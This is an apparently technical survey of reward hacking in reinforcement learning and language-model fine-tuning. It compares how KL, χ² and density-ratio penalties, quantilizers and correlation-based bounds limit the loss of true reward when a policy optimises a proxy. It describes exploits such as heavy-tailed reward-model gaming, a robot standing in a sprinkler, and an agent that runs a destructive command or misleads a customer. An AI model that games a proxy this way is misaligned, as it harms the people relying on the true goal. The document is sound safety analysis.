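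The proof works only because the designer fixes f and g before γ is chosen, so γ can be set close enough to 1 to defeat them. The harmful policy only doubles the probability of a rare action, so the penalty vanishes as γ approaches 1, while the proxy gain stays above (1−r)/8. The theorem does not cover a designer who knows γ and scales the penalty to match. In this environment, a coefficient of about 2.6/(1−γ) would reject the policy in the table, but a slightly smaller increase in the probability of leaving C would still gain more proxy reward than it lost to the penalty. This is because, for small changes, KL grows with the square of the change while the proxy gain grows linearly. A KL penalty on occupancy has the same weakness.

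The example is also less natural than the correlation makes it seem. The two rewards agree only in A and B, and no policy can influence the time spent there. In C and D, the only part that a policy controls, they are exact opposites, so every gain on the proxy is an equal loss of true reward, and the policy that maximises the penalised objective is harmful. This makes the theorem a stronger warning about guarantees, but we can infer little from it about how often an action penalty fails when the proxy is roughly right about what a policy can change.

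### Language models that write one response

The distinction disappears in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a language model receives a prompt and writes a response, and a reward model trained on human judgements scores the two together. The usual description treats the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action, after which the process ends. This is a contextual bandit, equivalent to a Markov decision process with γ = 0.

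The policy does not affect which prompts arrive, so each occupancy measure is the prompt distribution multiplied by the response probabilities. The prompt distribution then cancels from the density ratio. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that any f-divergence between the occupancy measures equals the same divergence between the response distributions, averaged over prompts. The factor 1/(1−γ) is 1, so it has no effect.

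One can also treat each token, a word or piece of a word, as a separate action. The state is then the text so far. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the occupancy KL in this description equals the discounted sum of the KLs at each token:

KL(μ_π, μ_b) = E_π[ Σ_t γᵗ · KL_t ],

where KL_t compares the two policies' probabilities for the next token. The right-hand side is K/(1−γ), since K is an average per step and this is a total. Their proof assumes that the environment is deterministic and that exactly one sequence of actions leads to each state. They remark that few other environments satisfy both conditions.

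The equality holds only for KL. If every token in a 500-token response has a χ² divergence of 0.01, regardless of the preceding tokens, the token divergences sum to 5. But the χ² divergence of the whole response is about 144, because χ² plus 1 is the product of 500 factors of 1.01. A designer who wants a χ² penalty on responses must therefore compute it from the probability of the whole response.

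### Full histories and coarser states

The first of the two conditions turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose the state records everything that has happened so far, and let the environment be as random as it likes. The probability of a particular history is a product of three kinds of factor: the chance of the starting state, the chances of the transitions, and the policy's action probabilities. The first two are the same for both policies and cancel from the density ratio. Each history also belongs to exactly one time step, so the discount weights cancel too. This leaves

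w = Π_(i≤t) π(a_i|h_i) / π_b(a_i|h_i),

where h_i is the history up to step i. The logarithm of w is a sum of log ratios, one per step. The occupancy KL averages this sum with weights (1−γ)γᵗ, and the log ratio from step i appears in every term from t = i onwards. Its total weight is (1−γ)(γⁱ + γⁱ⁺¹ + …) = γⁱ. Averaging each log ratio over the action chosen then gives the discounted sum of action KLs, exactly as for tokens. This argument is the chain rule for KL.

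Most environments use a coarser state, which merges many histories into one. Merging can only lower the occupancy KL. If the histories in a group have occupancies a_i under one policy and b_i under the other, with totals a and b, Jensen's inequality gives Σ a_i log(a_i/b_i) ≥ a log(a/b). So in any Markov decision process,

KL(μ_π, μ_b) ≤ K/(1−γ).

In the running example, the right-hand side is 100 · 0.0513 = 5.13 and the occupancy KL is 1.83. They differ because the coarse state merges all the waiting histories. With full histories, the density ratio is 1.05 on the first wait and nearly five million on the three-hundredth, whereas the coarse state gives every wait the same ratio of 6.3. The total variation distance is 0.84 in both descriptions, because every waiting history gains visits and so merging them cancels no differences. The extra KL comes from distinguishing histories by how long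 the agent has been waiting, which does not affect the true reward in this example.

This inequality also improves the limit on lost return. Applying Pinsker's inequality to the occupancy KL directly gives, for rewards between 0 and 1,

|J(π_b,R) − J(π,R)| ≤ √( K / (2(1−γ)) ).

The earlier upper bound, √(K/2)/(1−γ), comes from applying Pinsker's inequality to the actions in each state and then multiplying by 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, the new bound is a tenth as large. In the single-decision environment, with the policy with probability 0.9 as the base policy, the old bound is 1.56, the new one is 0.16, and the actual loss is 0.099. Keeping K below 0.0002 is enough to keep the loss below 0.1 at γ = 0.99. The policy that never acts has a K about 250 times this limit.

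So a limit on the total action KL over the horizon does limit the loss of true reward. How much loss a limit on the average per step allows varies with the environment, and both negative results depend on this. But a limit on the total can rule out harmless changes. If the base policy always presses the left of two useless buttons and the new policy presses the right one, the action KL is infinite although no reward is lost.

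A coarser state allows such changes, but it may also hide changes that matter. If the state is only today's warehouse, the occupancy KL between the inspector who alternates between warehouses and the one who keeps returning to the same warehouse is zero. Their action KL, with each choice conditioned on the previous day, is infinite, because one inspector always does what the other never does. Merging histories is safe when the true reward does not depend on the differences between them. Here too, judging whether this holds requires some knowledge of the true reward.

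### Agents with tools and conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of divergence to differ for language models once developers train them as agents, over multi-turn conversations or with access to tools. Their experiments cannot test this because their only language-model experiment trains the model on single responses.

The forecast needs qualification for KL. A user's replies and a tool's outputs are random, but the chain rule does not require determinism. If the state is the full transcript, the occupancy KL still equals the discounted sum of token KLs. The equality also holds when the agent changes something the transcript never shows, such as a file on a remote server, as long as the agent's choices depend only on the transcript. The server then follows the same rules under both policies, so its probabilities cancel like those of any other transition.

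The action KL can be large while the occupancy KL is zero if the designer measures occupancy on something coarser than the transcript, such as the contents of a customer database after each step. For example, two agents may phrase their commands differently but leave the database in the same condition. The coarser measure helps if the true reward depends only on the database. If the reward also depends on whether the agent told the customer the truth, the measure misses part of the harm.

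The difference between an average and a total also matters more in long tasks. Suppose the base policy runs a destructive command in one task out of 10,000 and the optimised policy runs it in half of them. Grouping transcripts by whether they contain the command shows that the undiscounted total KL per task is at least 3.9, which is a large shift. But if each transcript has 20,000 tokens, the average may be as little as 0.0002 per token. A developer could easily overlook the shift by monitoring the average per token instead of the total per task.

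## Which divergence controls which rewards

A bound based on total variation distance requires a known range for the true reward, and many true rewards have no known range. A designer who doesn't know how bad the worst outcome could be may still know how the reward varies under the base policy. Bounds based on other divergences require only this weaker knowledge.

To see how, we can write the loss as an average over the base policy's visits. With w for the density ratio and E_b for that average,

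J(π_b,R) − J(π,R) = E_b[ (1 − w) · (R − k) ],

where k is any constant, because 1 − w averages to zero. Each bound below separates the shift in w from the variation in R. The less one assumes about the reward, the more heavily the divergence must count large density ratios.

| Assumption about the true reward under the base policy | Measure of shift | Upper bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Range of at most M − m | Total variation (TV) | (M − m) · TV |
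| Tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, with scale s | KL | s · √(2·KL) |
| Standard deviation σ | χ² | σ · √χ² |
| Minus a non-negative cost with average c | Largest density ratio, W | (W − 1) · c |

### Light tails and KL

A reward is sub-Gaussian with scale s if E_b[e^(λ(R − J_b))] is at most e^(λ²s²/2) for every real λ, where J_b is the base policy's return. A normally distributed reward with standard deviation s meets this condition with equality.

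The bound follows from the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which states that for any function F of state-action pairs,

E_π[F] ≤ KL + log E_b[e^F].

The proof starts from the fact that E_b[e^F] is at least E_π[e^F/w]. By Jensen's inequality, log E_π[e^F/w] is at least E_π[F − log w], which equals E_π[F] − KL. With F = λ(J_b − R) and λ > 0, the formula gives λ · loss ≤ KL + λ²s²/2. Dividing by λ and choosing λ = √(2·KL)/s, which minimises the bound, gives a loss of at most s√(2·KL).

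*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the same inequality for gains and uses it to explain why reward gains in language-model experiments grow roughly as √KL. When the reward's tails are somewhat heavier, close to exponential, the bound has an extra term proportional to KL. Rewards between 0 and 1 are always sub-Gaussian with s = ½, so their bound is √(KL/2), the same ceiling that Pinsker's inequality gives.

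The bound can be exact. If the true reward is normally distributed under the base policy, and the optimised policy lowers its mean by three standard deviations without changing its spread, the KL divergence is 4.5 and the bound on the loss is also three standard deviations.

### Finite variance and χ²

Setting k = J_b and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

loss ≤ √(E_b[(w − 1)²]) · √(E_b[(R − J_b)²]) = σ√χ².

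The χ² bound requires only that the reward have finite variance. In the running example, σ is 0.366 and the policy that never acts has a χ² of 5.26, so the bound, σ√χ², is 0.84. This equals the actual loss because the density ratio in this example is a linear function of the reward.

Without subtracting J_b, the bound does not fall to zero when the two policies coincide. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses this version, which bounds the average of a function f under the new distribution by √(1+χ²) · √(E_b[f²]). It is still useful for bounding an error.

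For small shifts, χ² is about twice the KL, so the KL and χ² bounds nearly agree, but the gap between them grows as the shift gets larger. In the normal example above, χ² is e⁹ − 1, or about 8,100, and the χ² bound is 90s, while the loss is 3s. A designer who is sure the tails are light therefore gets a much tighter bound from KL.

### How KL fails under heavy tails

Suppose every task costs at least 1, and under the base policy the chance of a cost above x is x⁻³. The mean cost is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. An optimised policy moves 0.001 of the probability to costs above one million, where the average cost is 1.5 million. The mean cost rises by about 1,500.

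The base policy incurs such costs with probability 10⁻¹⁸, so the density ratio there is 10¹⁵. Its logarithm is only 34.5, and the policy visits these outcomes once in a thousand tasks, so they contribute 0.0345 to the KL. The other outcomes become slightly rarer, which lowers the total to 0.034 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). The χ² divergence is 0.001²/10⁻¹⁸, or 10¹². For a small shift spread evenly across outcomes, a KL of 0.034 corresponds to a χ² of about 0.07, and limiting χ² to 0.07 would have capped the rise in mean cost at 0.23.

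Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that no KL limit above zero is low enough. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They illustrate the result with another distribution whose tail falls as x⁻³, moving t^(−0.8) of the probability above a threshold t. Applied to the costs above, this gives:

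| Threshold t | Probability moved | Rise in mean cost | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 0.004 | 6 | 0.06 | 1.6 × 10⁴ |
| 10⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 24 | 0.0005 | 2.5 × 10⁸ |
| 10¹² | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 377 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.3 × 10¹⁶ |

Their first theorem is that, for every heavy-tailed distribution, the mean can rise without limit while the KL goes to zero. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail probability T(t) eventually exceeds e^(−at) for every a > 0. The proof moves c/t of the probability above t, which raises the mean by about c or more and makes the KL at most about (c/t) · log(1/T(t)). Under a heavy tail, log(1/T(t)) is eventually below a·t for every a > 0, so the KL goes to zero as t grows, for any fixed c, however large. Under an exponential tail, log(1/T(t)) grows in proportion to t, so the KL does not go to zero.

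Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models by multiplying the probability of every response that scores above t by the same factor. A token-by-token policy can produce exactly this distribution of responses. They note that the weakness comes from KL itself, so measuring KL between occupancy measures does not remove it.

### No gain, as distinct from a loss

The theorem has different consequences when applied to the proxy than when applied to the true reward. Kwa and colleagues apply it to the proxy, which they write as the true reward plus an error, R̃ = R + X. If the error has a heavy upper tail and the true reward has light tails, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy return with a KL close to zero. Because the true reward has light tails, a KL this small keeps their true return close to the base policy's, so almost all the gain in proxy return comes from the error.

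The true return barely falls, so this is at most a vanishing amount of reward hacking. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, similarly distinguish a weak form of the law, where over-optimising is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines which form occurs.

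A large loss at small KL requires the true reward to have a heavy lower tail, as with the costs above. Kwa and colleagues give stock trading as an example of heavy-tailed true reward. Clipping a trading program's reward to a bounded interval would rule out extreme proxy scores, but the program would then be penalised no more for a huge loss than for a large one.

The theorem also proves only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that training with a fixed KL penalty drives both the proxy return and the KL towards infinity, in which case the true return may rise too. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on KL. Once the proxy return is large, a policy can make its rare exploits more extreme with little increase in KL. It can also give up quality elsewhere to free up KL, then use that KL to make the exploits more frequent.

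### Independent errors and real reward models

None of this requires the error to be independent of the true reward, but Kwa and colleagues need independence for their positive result. If R and X are independent and light-tailed, and R has no upper limit, the policy that maximises the proxy return minus β·KL reaches an arbitrarily high true return as β approaches zero. When the relevant averages are finite, this policy multiplies each base probability by a constant times e^(R̃/β), which equals e^(R/β) · e^(X/β). Under independence, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of R, so R rises as if one had optimised it directly.

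Weaker conditions on the error, such as light tails and an average of zero at every value of the true reward R, do not guarantee that the true reward keeps rising. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which R is standard normal, and the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when R lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Nearly all outcomes with a very high proxy then have R between −1 and 1, because a very high proxy is more likely to come from a large error than from a large R. The true reward therefore stops rising. Its average tends to 1 as the proxy threshold rises, not to 0 as they state, because outcomes with R near 1 need a slightly smaller error to reach the threshold.

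*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and finds that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when the goal and the discrepancy both have light tails. The counterexample shows that this finding needs further conditions to hold for the limit of the average true reward.

Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that gave the highest-scoring sequence in 1 per cent of its responses would add more than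 13 nats of KL divergence and raise its mean score by less than 0.03, so this would be an inefficient way to exploit the reward model.

This is evidence against heavy tails in those models, but only within the range the samples cover. In the cost example, the largest of 30,000 samples would typically be about 30, so any conclusion about costs above a million would be an extrapolation. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Earlier experiments found that true reward falls when a policy is optimised too far against a learned proxy, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and true reward are not independent. If so, light tails alone do not make a KL penalty sufficient.

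### Quantilizers and a cap on the density ratio

A cost can be so heavy-tailed that its variance is infinite, which makes the χ² bound useless. If the designer knows only that the cost is never negative and averages c under the base policy, a cap W on the density ratio still works:

E_π[cost] = E_b[w · cost] ≤ W · c.

No smaller factor holds for every such cost, because the entire cost may come from the pair with the largest ratio. In the running example, the cost, defined as 1 minus the reward, averages 0.160 under the base policy. The largest ratio is 6.26, and the policy that never acts has a cost of 6.26 · 0.160 = 1.

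Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a decision rule around this cap. A q-quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. The density ratio is 1/q for these actions and 0 for the rest. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, states that the expected harm from sampling from the top tenth is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and from the top hundredth at most 100 times. If human employees defraud a client in one task out of 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that imitates them does so in at most one task out of 100.

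The rule also earns as much proxy reward as the cap permits. A policy that can multiply each action's original probability by at most 1/q does best by applying the full factor to the highest-scoring actions until the probabilities sum to 1. Taylor proved this too, as the LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* recounts.

Shrinking q can lower the true reward even while the proxy keeps rising. Sampling from the top fraction q means keeping only outcomes above a proxy threshold, which Kwa and colleagues also analysed. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. Meanwhile, the loss that the bound allows grows as 1/q.

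The guarantee depends on the hidden cost being non-negative. Suppose half of the base policy's actions bring an unrecorded benefit of a million and the other half an unrecorded harm of a million, so the average is zero. If the harmful half scores higher on the proxy, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses only harmful actions. The post concludes that when hidden rewards can be positive or negative without limit, only imitating the base policy has a guarantee.

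Quantilizers are also weaker when choices repeat, because one with q = 0.1 that chooses separately at each of ten steps can multiply the probability of a particular sequence by 10¹⁰. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* instead treats the hidden cost as an unknown penalty in the reward function of a Markov decision process, and gives an algorithm that finds the best policy in polynomial time. One can also cap the occupancy ratio at W. Because return is linear in occupancy, this limits the discounted cost of the entire run to W times the base policy's.

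A comment on *explained simply quantilizers* describes an easy way to approximate a quantilizer with a language model, which is to draw n responses from the base policy and keep the one with the highest proxy score. No response becomes more than n times as likely, so the expected value of a non-negative cost grows at most n-fold. By Mroueh's formulas, the best-of-100 policy has a KL divergence from the base policy of at most 3.6 and a χ² divergence of at most 49. A quantilizer with the same cap of 100 has a KL of 4.6 and a χ² of 99.

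### What the stricter penalty costs

Laidlaw and colleagues compare KL and χ² by how much a visit adds to each, as a function of the log-ratio d = log w. Up to terms that average to a constant, a visit adds d to KL and e^d to χ². A visit that is ten times as likely as under the base policy adds 2.3 to the average that defines KL and 10 − 1 = 9 to the one that defines χ². At a ratio of one million, it adds 13.8 and 999,999.

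The choice of divergence changes which policy is best. For single responses, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the optimum under a limit on each divergence. Under KL, the density ratio is proportional to e^(R̃/β), where the limit determines β. Under χ², it is proportional to the amount by which R̃ exceeds a threshold, and is zero below it. If two responses score 10 and 20 above the threshold, the second's density ratio is twice the first's under χ², but about 22,000 times the first's under KL with β = 1.

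A divergence that tightly limits rare behaviour also limits rare good behaviour. Suppose the base policy solves a hard problem in one attempt out of 1,000, and the true reward on other tasks is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A KL limit of 5 and a χ² limit of 10 both keep the loss on those other tasks below 3.2σ. On the hard problem, the KL limit allows the success rate to rise to about 80 per cent, while the χ² limit allows only about 10 per cent. If the reward on the other tasks had a heavy lower tail, however, the KL limit would not bound the loss on them. The choice therefore depends on whether the designer is more concerned about rare disasters or about losing rare successes, and χ² suits a base policy that already does the right thing fairly often.

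Some methods, such as the one in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), add the KL and χ² penalties together. The density ratio w then satisfies log w + w = score − constant. The w term dominates when the ratio is large, as under χ², and the log w term dominates when it is small, so no response drops to probability zero. Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use χ² when training directly on preference data, and *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) extends the analysis to f-divergences in general. According to *ARMOR* (2026), researchers who train models on tasks with checkable answers have mainly used alternative divergences for a different purpose, to keep responses diverse.

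Zhang and colleagues tested the tail argument using Rényi divergences, a family with a parameter called the order. Order 1 is KL, order 2 is log(1+χ²), and higher orders weigh large ratios more heavily. They prove that a divergence of any order above 1 limits the gain in reward when tails fall as e^(−x^θ), even for θ below 1, where KL does not. For large shifts, their ceiling grows as a power of the divergence, while σ√χ² grows exponentially in the order-2 divergence. But their ceiling does not vanish at zero shift, and it does not apply to tails such as x⁻³, which σ√χ² covers.

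In their main experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on proxy scores from a small reward model and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each proxy score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, which preserves the ranking of responses. The stronger reward model's scores rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under divergence penalties of orders 2 to 10.

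The comparison favours the higher orders because every run used the same penalty coefficient, 1. For any given policy, a Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so the higher orders imposed an equal or larger penalty. A KL run with a larger coefficient would show how much of the benefit comes from how the higher orders weight large ratios.

A second experiment trained a policy to find token sequences that a reward model overrates, without altering the model's scores. With a KL penalty, the policy's score on a separate reward model again rose and then fell, whereas with penalties of orders 2 and 4 it plateaued. The trained policies' scores also had heavier upper tails under KL, but the bounds depend on the tails under the base policy. The experiment therefore shows that χ²-like penalties can help against such exploits, but not that the base policy's scores were heavy-tailed.

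## Bounds for a proxy that correlates with the true reward

The bounds so far limit the loss of true reward but cannot guarantee a gain. Guaranteeing a gain requires an assumption about how the proxy relates to the true reward, and real proxies must be able to satisfy it.

### Unhackable proxies

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all stochastic policies, only near-trivial pairs of rewards are unhackable, meaning that no change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. Unhackability would be the simplest assumption to make about the proxy and the true reward, but this result shows that it is too restrictive.

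We can show why with a policy that tosses a coin at the start and then follows one of two other policies throughout. Suppose a pair is unhackable and neither reward gives every policy the same return. Some policy must then be best under both rewards, because otherwise the two rewards would rank their respective best policies in opposite orders. For the same reason, some policy is worst under both. We can rescale the rewards so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. Suppose another policy scores 0.6 on the proxy and 0.4 on the true reward. A fair coin toss between the best and worst policies scores 0.5 on both, so switching from the coin toss to this policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. That contradicts unhackability. A suitably weighted coin gives the same contradiction for any policy whose two scores differ, so every policy must have the same rescaled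 score under both rewards.

A policy that looks only at the current state can replace the coin toss. Some such policy has the same occupancy measure, because occupancy measures form a convex set. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that come close to the best proxy return, so comparing only those policies does not avoid it.

Unhackable pairs do exist when the set of policies is finite. Suppose the cleaning robot must either clean a room or leave it. The true reward is the number of clean rooms, and the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen. A plan with a higher proxy score cleans at least one more of the attic and bedroom and gives up at most the kitchen, so the true reward never falls. But the pair becomes hackable if the robot may also randomise. Switching from always cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the attic half the time raises the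 proxy from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.5. Reinforcement learning usually adjusts probabilities gradually, so the finite case is of little use here.

Another candidate is a limit on the proxy's error. If the proxy is within c of the true reward on every state-action pair, a policy's proxy and true returns differ by at most c, so the true gain is at least the proxy gain minus 2c. This holds for every policy and doesn't require measuring a shift. However, Laidlaw and colleagues find that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the two rewards differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. For instance, when a car parks on the highway ramp, the commute times of the cars behind it grow without limit while mean velocity stays high.

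### Correlation under the base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues start from the idea that a designer usually pictures some ordinary range of behaviour and chooses a reward that tracks the goal within it. Among human drivers, for example, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The proxy only has to be informative about the goal in the states and actions that the base policy visits.

To make this precise, take each reward, subtract the base policy's return, and divide by the reward's standard deviation over the base policy's visits. Call the results z for the true reward and z̃ for the proxy. Both then have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The proxy is r-correlated if

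E_b[ z̃ · z ] = r, with r > 0.

This is the ordinary correlation coefficient. It does not depend on the units of either reward, so a proxy in metres per second can stand in for a true reward in minutes. It excludes a proxy that is the opposite of the true reward. The average leaves out pairs that the base policy never visits and gives little weight to pairs it rarely visits, so the two rewards may disagree on those pairs by almost any amount.

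Laidlaw and colleagues checked the definition in five environments: the traffic simulator, the insulin simulator, a simulated pandemic in which the policy sets lockdown rules, a language model, and a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy. Training on the proxy alone broke the correlation and reduced the true return below the base policy's.

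A proxy can be good without correlating positively with the true reward, because the definition compares the two rewards at the same step. Suppose each job takes two steps, and the proxy gives 1 for starting it while the true reward gives 1 for finishing it. If every job that is started gets finished, the true return is always γ times the proxy return, so optimising the proxy also optimises the true reward. But if the base policy spends half its time idle, a quarter starting jobs and a quarter finishing them, the correlation is about −1/3. A designer who notices the mismatch can fix it by giving the proxy reward one step later.

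### A lower bound on the true gain

Let m be the proxy gain in standard deviations, which is the average of z̃ over the optimised policy's visits. Let g be the true gain in the same kind of unit, the average of z. Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues states that, for any policy that meets the support condition,

g ≥ ( m − √((1−r²)·χ²) ) / r,

where χ² is the divergence between the two occupancy measures.

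The proof splits the proxy into two parts. One part is r·z, the best linear prediction of the proxy from the true reward. The other is the remainder, e = z̃ − r·z, which is the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain. Under the base policy, e has mean 0, and its variance is

1 + r² − 2r·r = 1 − r².

Under the optimised policy, the average of e is m − r·g. We can write this average with the density ratio w and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as in the χ² bound on losses:

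m − r·g = E_b[ (w − 1)·e ] ≤ √χ² · √(1−r²).

Solving for g gives the theorem. A rise in the proxy comes either from the true reward or from the remainder, and a small shift can raise the remainder only slightly. If the proxy rises by more than the remainder can account for, the true reward must have risen too.

The tomato grid shows how the bound applies to an exploit. The true reward depends on how many tomatoes are watered, but the proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. Suppose the base policy stands there in one step out of 1,000, and the true reward in that step is average. The proxy overstates it by three standard deviations but is exact everywhere else. The correlation is then 0.9955, which most designers would consider excellent.

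Suppose a policy stands in the sprinkler a tenth of the time and otherwise behaves as before. The proxy gain m is 0.296 and the true gain is 0. The density ratio at the sprinkler is 100, so χ² is 9.81 and its square root is 3.13. Since √(1−r²) is 0.0944, the term to subtract is 0.0944 · 3.13, or 0.296, and the bound is exactly 0. The exploit could not have been detected from the correlation alone, but it raises χ² because the robot can reach it only by visiting a rare state far more often.

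The result is in standard deviations of the true reward, and the designer usually does not know how large that standard deviation is. Without it, the designer can still determine the sign of the gain, but not its absolute size. A certified gain of 0.4 standard deviations may be a very small increase in true reward if the base policy earns nearly the same true reward at every step.

### Does a weaker correlation help?

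Because the bound divides by r, a lower correlation might seem to give a larger gain. Lemma A.2 of Laidlaw and colleagues removes this impression. The proxy gain cannot be chosen freely, since applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to z̃ itself gives m ≤ √χ². Putting this largest possible value into the theorem shows that the lower bound is at most

√χ² · (1 − √(1−r²)) / r.

The factor after √χ² increases with r. It is about r/2 for small r, 0.15 at r = 0.3, 0.5 at r = 0.8 and 1 at r = 1. The paper's text describes the lower bound as decreasing in r, but under the formula it increases.

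The bound also increases with r when m and χ² stay fixed. Its derivative with respect to r is (√χ²/√(1−r²) − m)/r², which is positive because m is at most √χ². When the bound is negative, dividing by a small r makes it more negative. With r = 0.3, χ² = 1 and m = 0.6, it allows a loss of 1.18 standard deviations. The χ² bound from the previous section, which assumes nothing about the proxy, limits the loss to 1, so in such cases the theorem gives a weaker bound despite using the correlation.

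### The exact worst case

Liu and colleagues asked which true reward, among all those with correlation r to the proxy, would be worst for a given policy. The answer is a sharper bound:

g ≥ r·m − √(1−r²) · √(χ² − m²).

One derivation of the bound uses Lagrange multipliers, one for each assumption about the true reward: its mean, its variance and its correlation with the proxy. Another is geometric and needs only one fact about angles.

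Treat each function of state-action pairs as a vector, and define the product of two vectors as the average of their product under the base policy. The length of a vector with mean 0 is then its standard deviation, and the cosine of the angle between two such vectors is their correlation. Three vectors matter here:

- The true reward z and the proxy z̃ both have length 1. The cosine of the angle θ between them is r.
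- The shift w − 1 has length √χ². Its product with z̃ is the proxy gain m, so the cosine of the angle φ between the shift and the proxy is m/√χ².

The true gain g is the product of the shift with z, or √χ² times the cosine of the angle between them. The designer knows φ from measurement and θ by assumption, but not the direction in which z leans away from z̃. If z leans directly away from the shift, the angle between them is θ + φ, which is the worst case. Therefore

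g ≥ √χ² · cos(θ + φ).

Expanding the cosine of the sum gives the formula of Liu and colleagues. For every policy, some true reward with correlation r produces exactly the gain this formula gives, so a larger bound needs further information that rules this reward out, such as a known range for the true reward.

The four-state environment in which penalties on actions failed is an example. There r is 0.5, so θ is 60 degrees. The harmful policy has a proxy gain of 0.083 and a √χ² of 0.166. The ratio is 0.5, so φ is also 60 degrees. The exact worst case is 0.166 · cos 120°, or −0.083, which equals the policy's actual change in true reward. The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues is looser, at −0.12. No environment with this correlation and this shift could produce a larger loss, because the true reward and the policy's shift lie in the same plane as the proxy, on opposite sides of it.

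### Comparing the two bounds

The two formulas look different, but they become positive at the same point. The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues is positive when m exceeds √(1−r²) · √χ². The exact worst case is positive when θ + φ is below 90 degrees, which means that the cosine of φ exceeds the sine of θ. Since these are m/√χ² and √(1−r²), the condition is the same:

m/√χ² > √(1−r²).

Both bounds therefore certify the same policies and differ only in the size of the gain. For r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the condition is m > 0.6, and the two formulas give:

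| Proxy gain m | Bound of Laidlaw and colleagues | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 0.375 | 0.458 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.375 | −0.332 |
| 0 | −0.750 | −0.600 |

The bounds meet at zero because of the Cauchy–Schwarz step in the proof of Theorem 5.1, which is an equality only when the shift is proportional to the remainder e. Because e is uncorrelated with the true reward, a shift in that direction leaves the true return unchanged. So unless r is 1 or there is no shift, the theorem can be exact only for a policy whose true gain is zero. For every other policy, it understates a guaranteed gain or overstates a possible loss.

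Either formula will do for a designer who only wants to know whether a trained policy is safe to adopt, but the choice matters when comparing policies. With r = 0.8 again, the theorem guarantees a gain of 0.375 for the policy with m = 0.9 and χ² = 1, and 0.30 for a more cautious policy with m = 0.6 and χ² = 0.36. The exact formula reverses the ranking, guaranteeing 0.458 for the first policy and 0.48 for the cautious one. The cautious policy's shift lies entirely in the direction of the proxy, since m equals √χ². The exact formula does not penalise the part of a shift that produces the proxy gain, because it subtracts m² from χ².

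### What a weak proxy can certify

The ratio m/√χ² is the correlation, under the base policy, between the density ratio and the proxy. It is high if the optimised policy visits pairs more often in proportion to their proxy reward and changes nothing else. Squaring the condition for a certified gain gives

corr(w, R̃)² + corr(R̃, R)² > 1.

This is a general fact about correlations. If A correlates with B, and B with C, then A is guaranteed to correlate with C only if the two squared correlations add up to more than 1. Here A is the change in visits, B is the proxy and C is the true reward.

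We can also read the condition as a limit on side effects. The part of χ² that lies in the direction of the proxy is m². The rest comes from changes in behaviour that do not change the proxy return, and it must make up a share of χ² smaller than r². The last two columns of the following table show both bounds for a policy with m = 0.9 and χ² = 1, for which this share is 19 per cent.

| Correlation r | Ratio m/√χ² must exceed | Share of χ² unrelated to the proxy must be below | Bound of Laidlaw and colleagues | Exact worst case |
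|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.954 | 9% | −0.180 | −0.146 |
| 0.5 | 0.866 | 25% | 0.068 | 0.073 |
| 0.8 | 0.600 | 64% | 0.375 | 0.458 |
| 0.95 | 0.312 | 90% | 0.619 | 0.719 |

With r = 0.3, either bound is positive only if the policy achieves more than 95 per cent of the largest proxy gain that any shift of the same χ² could produce. Few trained policies are likely to do so, because a policy that seeks out high-scoring state-action pairs also passes through other states on the way and picks up harmless habits. Suppose a policy presses a useless button in half of all steps, while the base policy pressed it in one step out of 100. This habit alone makes χ² at least 24, so a proxy with r = 0.8 would have to rise by about three standard deviations before either bound became positive.

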